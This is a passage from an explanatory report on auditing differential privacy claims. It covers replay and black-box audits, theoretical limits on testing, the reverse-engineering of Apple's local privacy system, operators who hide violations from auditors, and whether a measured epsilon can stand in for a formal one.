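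Other methods are meant to rule out whole classes of faults before the program runs. Fuzz and Duet are programming languages that track how much each value can change when one person's data change (its sensitivity), and they reject programs whose privacy they cannot establish. OpenDP and Tumult Analytics are libraries for ordinary programming languages. The user builds an analysis from approved steps, and the library tracks the sensitivity and sets the noise.

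| Method | Effort | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box audit | Thousands of runs or more | The whole program, for the pairs and events tested |
| Record-and-replay | Marking the noise components, then two runs per pair | Sensitivity and surrounding code, for the pairs tested |
| Replay with sampling | Also thousands of runs of each untrusted component | The components too, approximately |
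| Fuzz or Duet | Rewriting the program in a special language | All datasets, if the built-in components are correct |
| OpenDP or Tumult Analytics | Rebuilding the analysis from approved steps | All datasets, if the approved steps are correct |

The black-box audits of synthetic data were practical but not quick. Fitting 10,000 models took 35 minutes to 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the implementation. The PATE-GAN audit trained 24,000 models. By contrast, Cebere and colleagues needed only a few days to audit all 12 libraries, including time to understand unfamiliar code, and a few hours to audit their own code.

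Replay requires control over the random number generator, so it cannot be used with hardware sources of randomness, and distributed systems such as Tumult Analytics are difficult to test. Developers also have to choose which intermediate values to check for equality, and they may overlook one. The log doesn't show when two components process separate groups of people, so adding their epsilons can overstate the total.

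Cebere and colleagues recommend using the libraries of approved steps wherever possible. Existing data pipelines often cannot use them, because switching may mean rewriting much of the code. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the approved steps. For example, OpenDP's sums and noise had the rounding faults described earlier, which neither its design nor a replay would reveal.

Cryptographic proofs can convince an outsider that an organisation ran the algorithm it described, without revealing the data. A proof will still be valid if that algorithm adds too little noise, so it doesn't establish that the claimed epsilon holds.

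## What an audit can and cannot establish about a deployed system

If an audit's lower bound on epsilon exceeds the claimed value, the claim is false at the stated confidence. If the bound is below the claimed value, the auditor knows only that one distinguisher, on one pair of datasets, did not detect a violation. Either result applies to the deployed system only if the auditor tested the program that the organisation uses.

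### Checks before reporting a violation

The audit and the claim must refer to the same thing, and several mistakes can make a correct program appear to fail.

An audit can appear to refute a correct claim if the auditor used the wrong neighbour relation. Epsilon for a histogram is twice as large under replace-one as under add/remove, so an auditor who replaces a record can find a larger epsilon than a correct add/remove claim states.

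Auditing with the wrong delta has a similar effect. The earlier count with Gaussian noise has an epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001, but 4.89 at a delta of 0.000001. A tight audit that uses the smaller delta could report a violation even though the claim of 4.38 is correct at the larger one.

Auditors also change the mechanism to make it easier to test. For example, if an auditor forces the canary into every DP-SGD batch, the guarantee loses the benefit of random sampling, so the result can't be meaningfully compared directly with the original claim. The auditor should confirm that the tested version is the deployed one and that no test setting, such as a fixed random seed, is still active.

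Finally, the auditor may have kept trying until one attempt succeeded. If each of 20 independent audits has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The simplest remedy is to repeat the successful attack on fresh runs at a stricter confidence level and report the number of earlier attempts.

### How much assurance a pass gives

Annamalai and colleagues define an audit as correct if it accepts every mechanism that satisfies its claim. Because a useless audit that accepts everything would meet this definition, they set three further goals. An audit should need few runs, test the whole implementation without drastic changes to it, and give a bound close to the true epsilon. They conclude that audits of realistic uses of DP-SGD are still far from getting a tight bound from few runs.

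An auditor can measure how strongly a pass counts as evidence against a fault by planting one in a copy of the program, for example by halving the noise, and running the same audit on the copy. Suppose one in five comparable programs has a fault of this kind. If the audit catches 95% of such faults, a pass reduces the probability of a fault from 20% to about 1%. If it catches only 10%, a pass reduces the probability only to about 18%. The calculation applies only to faults like the planted one.

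### Why no number of runs can certify pure differential privacy

Suppose a program normally publishes a correctly noised count, but prints the entire dataset with probability one in a billion. The printout identifies the dataset with certainty, so the program satisfies no finite epsilon at δ = 0. An auditor who makes a million runs on each of two neighbouring datasets has a 99.8% chance of never seeing the printout. About three billion runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but a program that prints the data once in a trillion runs would probably still pass that larger audit.

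*Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves the general result for an auditor who may choose the datasets and run the program repeatedly, but who knows nothing about its inner workings. The program's owner may be hostile. The auditor must have at least a 2/3 chance of accepting a program that satisfies the claim, and at least a 2/3 chance of rejecting any program whose true epsilon exceeds the claim by more than a chosen margin.

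The proof compares two programs that nearly always give the same output, but occasionally give a rare one. For a claimed epsilon of 1, the probabilities of the rare output could be:

| Program | Rare output on D | Rare output on D′ | True epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | e^(−21) | e^(−20) | 1 |
| Faulty | e^(−21) | e^(−40) | 19 |

The rare output appears in at most about two runs per billion, so telling the programs apart takes hundreds of millions of runs. Replacing 20 with a larger number A, and 21 and 40 with A + 1 and 2A, makes the violation larger but harder to detect, and the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to e^A/A. Since A can be any size, no fixed number of runs is enough for every program. Knowing the average output the program should give on each dataset doesn't help, because such a rare output hardly changes the average.

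A positive delta makes testing possible because it permits failures that are rare enough. A program that prints its data once in a billion runs satisfies a claim with a delta of one in a billion, even though the printout exposes everyone at once. But testing still takes an enormous number of runs for the deltas that developers usually choose. In the table, α is the smallest excess over the claimed delta that the auditor wants to detect, n is the number of possible outputs, and β is the smallest probability of any output on any dataset. The entries show how the number of runs per dataset grows, leaving out constants and the effect of epsilon.

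| Claim | Program unknown | Owner supplies the output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (δ = 0) | No finite number suffices | (ln n)/(α²β²) is enough, where α is the excess epsilon |
| Approximate (δ > 0) | n/α² is enough; almost n, and at least 1/α², are necessary | √n/α² is enough |

The factor 1/α² arises when the excess probability falls on a common output. For instance, an output's probability might exceed the permitted 0.55 by 0.00000001. Detecting this takes around 10^16 runs, or about four months at a billion runs per second. Gilbert and McMillan give 0.00000001 as a typical delta, so checking that the true delta is not twice the claimed one takes roughly this many runs.

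The auditor does not have to trust the owner for the right-hand column. The auditor first checks by calculation that the probabilities the owner supplied satisfy the claim, then checks that the program's outputs match them. This takes fewer runs than estimating the probabilities from scratch. For pure differential privacy, it works only if every possible output is reasonably likely on every dataset. Laplace noise does not meet this condition because outputs far out in its long tails are very unlikely.

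Gilbert and McMillan also show that verifying a guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose an auditor has a valid test that needs r outputs from each dataset. Suppose also that someone has r outputs from a program that clearly violates the guarantee, and wants to know whether they came from D or D′. They can run the program on D to generate r more outputs, then give both batches to the test. If the first batch also came from D, the two batches look like outputs of a perfectly private program, and the test will probably accept. If it came from D′, the test will probably reject. The original r outputs are therefore enough to identify the dataset. If a guarantee can be verified with few outputs, it cannot be very strong, because programs that exceed it only slightly can be broken with few outputs.

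This is a minimum, and the number of samples actually needed depends on the program. For a survey answer protected by coin flips at an epsilon of 0.1, about 75 independent reports are enough to tell a "yes" from a "no" with probability 2/3. The enormous figures arise because the violation may be anywhere in an unknown program. An auditor who knows that a program adds Laplace noise to a count needs to check only the sensitivity and the noise scale, but has to read the code to know that the program works this way.

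All these figures are for one pair of datasets. An auditor can draw pairs at random and accept failures on a small fraction γ of them, but must then test on the order of 1/γ pairs to detect failures more frequent than that. Accepting some failures also weakens the guarantee for the people who need it most, because a random draw will usually miss someone like the only patient with a rare disease.

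### What outsiders can reach

Google Research points out that differential privacy is a property of the mechanism, not of any single output. Someone who has only a published table therefore cannot check its epsilon. They would need to rerun the program that produced it on inputs they choose.

An auditor can run open-source code outside the organisation that deployed it, but this does not show which settings the organisation used, how it prepared the data, or how many other results it released from the same records. Finding out how many other results it released requires access to the organisation's budget ledger, which records how much epsilon it has used.

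### Reverse-engineering Apple's system

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would collect some usage data under local differential privacy, with noise added on the user's device. It did not publish its epsilon. Outsiders could examine the code that added the noise because it ran on the device, but only in compiled form.

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered Apple's system over about six months. They used a disassembler to make the compiled code readable and a debugger to watch it run. They typed emoji and misspelled words into the Notes app and followed each item into a local database and then into the report files sent to Apple. They found the epsilon for each type of data and the number of items allowed per day in configuration files, and changed these settings to confirm what each one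 controlled.

| Data type | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The link feature did not seem to work on macOS, so the limit on epsilon there was 6 per day. On iOS 10.1.1, which allowed only one new word per day, it was 14. The system renewed this allowance daily and carried over any unused part, so the total had no upper limit. At 14 per day, it could reach 420 in 30 days.

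The database also contained a budget ledger, which an outside auditor rarely gets to see. Its balance fell by one for every item sent, regardless of the item's epsilon, so it did not measure privacy loss. The balance jumped twice in six months. Tang and colleagues could not explain why, but they suggested that Apple's server might have triggered the change.

Apple had not stated an epsilon, so the study had no claim to refute. It also tested the noise only partly. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the random choices for new words used the configured epsilon, but said it was difficult to verify the algorithms from compiled code. They also found that the reports named the feature and language the user was using, and possibly the region, without any randomisation.

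Apple disputed the totals in a September 2017 reply to Wired. It said the researchers had added up the epsilons for different types of data as if someone could link them, whereas Apple did not combine those types, build profiles of individuals over time or keep identifiers such as IP addresses. It also stressed that users had to opt in. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, answered that differential privacy is meant to hold even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other protections without users knowing.

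Korolova is right that a guarantee against Apple itself has to cover everything Apple receives from a device, which under composition means adding up the epsilons of the individual reports. Apple's policies may well reduce the practical risk, but they operate on its servers, where nobody outside the company could check them.

Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, told Wired that at an epsilon of 14, a single report from a phone can raise the probability that its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition to about 50%. The arithmetic is correct, since e^14 is about 1.2 million, but it assumes that the whole epsilon applies to one fact. Most of the iPhone's 14 came from ten separate app links. A habit that showed only in the daily emoji reports would have taken two weeks to use up the same amount.

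Apple has since published a *Differential Privacy Overview*. An archived version gives an epsilon of 4 for emoji and 2 for types of health data, each with one report per day. The emoji figure is four times the one Tang and colleagues found. The digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed Apple's statement that it stores no identifiers with the reports, but noted that Apple had not refuted the finding that epsilon grows without limit over time. By contrast, Google told Chrome users that a similar system had a lifetime epsilon limit of 8 or 9, and published the code.

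In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London showed how an attacker with several noisy reports from one person could infer which group of items that person prefers. Brogan, in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*, gives emoji skin tone and political leanings as examples. The attack needs reports linked to one person, which Apple says it prevents. More recently, Apple has described using differential privacy to find popular prompts for its AI features and to choose realistic synthetic emails, using a voting method much like Private Evolution. In that description, Apple says that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it, but gives no epsilon to test.

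### Operators who set out to pass

The most direct way to cheat is to give the auditor a correct program and run a different one on real data, which no test of the audited program can detect.

An operator can also cheat with a single program. In *Curator Attack*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied tools that estimate epsilon from outputs alone, including DP-Sniper and Delta-Siege. These tools can't measure small probabilities accurately, so some deliberately ignore rare events. A malicious operator can hide a privacy violation in those events.

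Suppose an auditor tests a claim of epsilon = 1 and considers only events with a probability of at least 1% on both datasets. The program publishes a person's record in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise satisfies epsilon = 0.96. The auditor's best event has a probability of 0.01 without the person and at most e^0.96 × 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.0271, with them. Even an auditor who knew both probabilities exactly would get a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.998, just below the claim. Yet the program satisfies no finite epsilon at δ = 0, and a service that runs it a million times will publish about 1,000 records.

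Wang and colleagues built deceptive versions of standard mechanisms that passed three such tools, and found that audits of DP-SGD can miss overstated privacy claims. They also found tools that sometimes rejected valid claims. They conclude that missing fewer violations may require more than black-box access. In the example above, anyone who read the code would see the branch that publishes the record.

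The cryptographic proofs mentioned earlier, known as zero-knowledge proofs, guard against an operator who swaps programs. The operator first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data without revealing them. The operator then runs an agreed program and publishes the output with a proof that this program produced it from the committed data. An operator who could choose the noise freely could still pick values that cancel out or carry a message. One solution is to derive the noise from random numbers that the verifier helped generate.

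As Cebere and colleagues note, such a proof does not show that the agreed program satisfies its claimed epsilon. It also cannot show that the operator committed to the true data or released nothing else. An audit complements the proof by examining the agreed program, while the proof shows that the published result came from that program.

### What to ask for and what to report

The NIST guidelines, SP 800-226, arrange the evaluation of a privacy claim as a pyramid. Epsilon and the protected unit are at the top, the algorithms and their implementation are in the middle, and security, trust and data collection are at the base. A weakness lower down can make epsilon meaningless. An audit mostly tests the middle layer, so it would not detect, for example, that too many staff have access to the original data.

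The general auditing procedure that Annamalai and colleagues describe has eight inputs, and an auditor who reports all of them allows others to repeat the test. They can be set out as a one-page audit card. Here it is for the hospital count, with three further entries that help a reader judge the result:

| Entry | Hospital count |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Count with Laplace noise of scale 1; exact version of the code |
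| Claim | ε = 1, δ = 0, add/remove, per patient |
| Permitted data | Up to two visits per patient |
| Runs | 10,000 on each dataset |
| Canaries | One patient with two matching rows |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Attack | Guess "present" if the output is at least 2 |
| Calculation | Clopper-Pearson bounds in the direct formula |
| Access and changes | Final outputs only; code unchanged |
| Attempts | One pair and one threshold, both fixed in advance |
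| Result | Epsilon is at least 1.91; claim refuted |

If the program had passed, the card should also state which planted faults the same audit could detect.

### Whether a low measured epsilon can excuse a weak formal one

Developers of large models often have to choose between a formal epsilon too large to guarantee much privacy and a model too inaccurate to use. Cyffers cites ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, on which the best models reach about 90% accuracy without privacy and a fully private one reached 39.2% at an epsilon of 8. Developers may be tempted to add only a little noise and rely on the leakage measured by an audit.

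The formal epsilon may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. The DP-SGD proof, for instance, assumes one who sees every intermediate model. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, an article prompted by the Apple findings, Francis argues that insisting on a low formal epsilon restricts useful analysis more than the real risk justifies. Francis helped design Diffix, which makes no epsilon claim.

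Cyffers objects that measurements based on today's attacks are unlikely to remain valid as attacks improve. The black-box audits of DP-SGD described earlier support this. Their bounds on MNIST rose from about a tenth of the claimed epsilon in 2021 to about two-thirds in 2024, once auditors also chose the starting parameters. A developer who had set the noise from the earlier measurements would have underestimated what the final model could reveal to an attacker who chose the starting parameters.

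Measured values also do not add up across releases as formal epsilons do. If an audit measures an epsilon of 1 for each of two models, this does not show that the pair leaks at most 2, because neither measurement was an upper limit. Cyffers argues that anyone proposing an alternative to differential privacy should explain how it handles repeated releases and later processing of the output.

A developer can sometimes defend a large epsilon by analysis instead. Cyffers considers a user who reports one of 3,790 emoji through a generalised version of the 1965 coin-flip survey. The user needs an epsilon of about 9.3 to report the true emoji 75% of the time, as the original survey does for yes-or-no answers. Even at this epsilon, an observer with no prior knowledge is wrong as often as in the original survey. An observer who already knows that the emoji is one of two particular ones learns far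 more, because if one of those two is reported, it is about 11,000 times as likely as the other to be the true emoji. Unlike an audit result, both statements will remain true whatever attacks researchers invent.

The epsilon measured by an audit cannot replace a formal bound, but it is useful for choosing between two training methods with the same formal epsilon or for deciding which leak to fix first.
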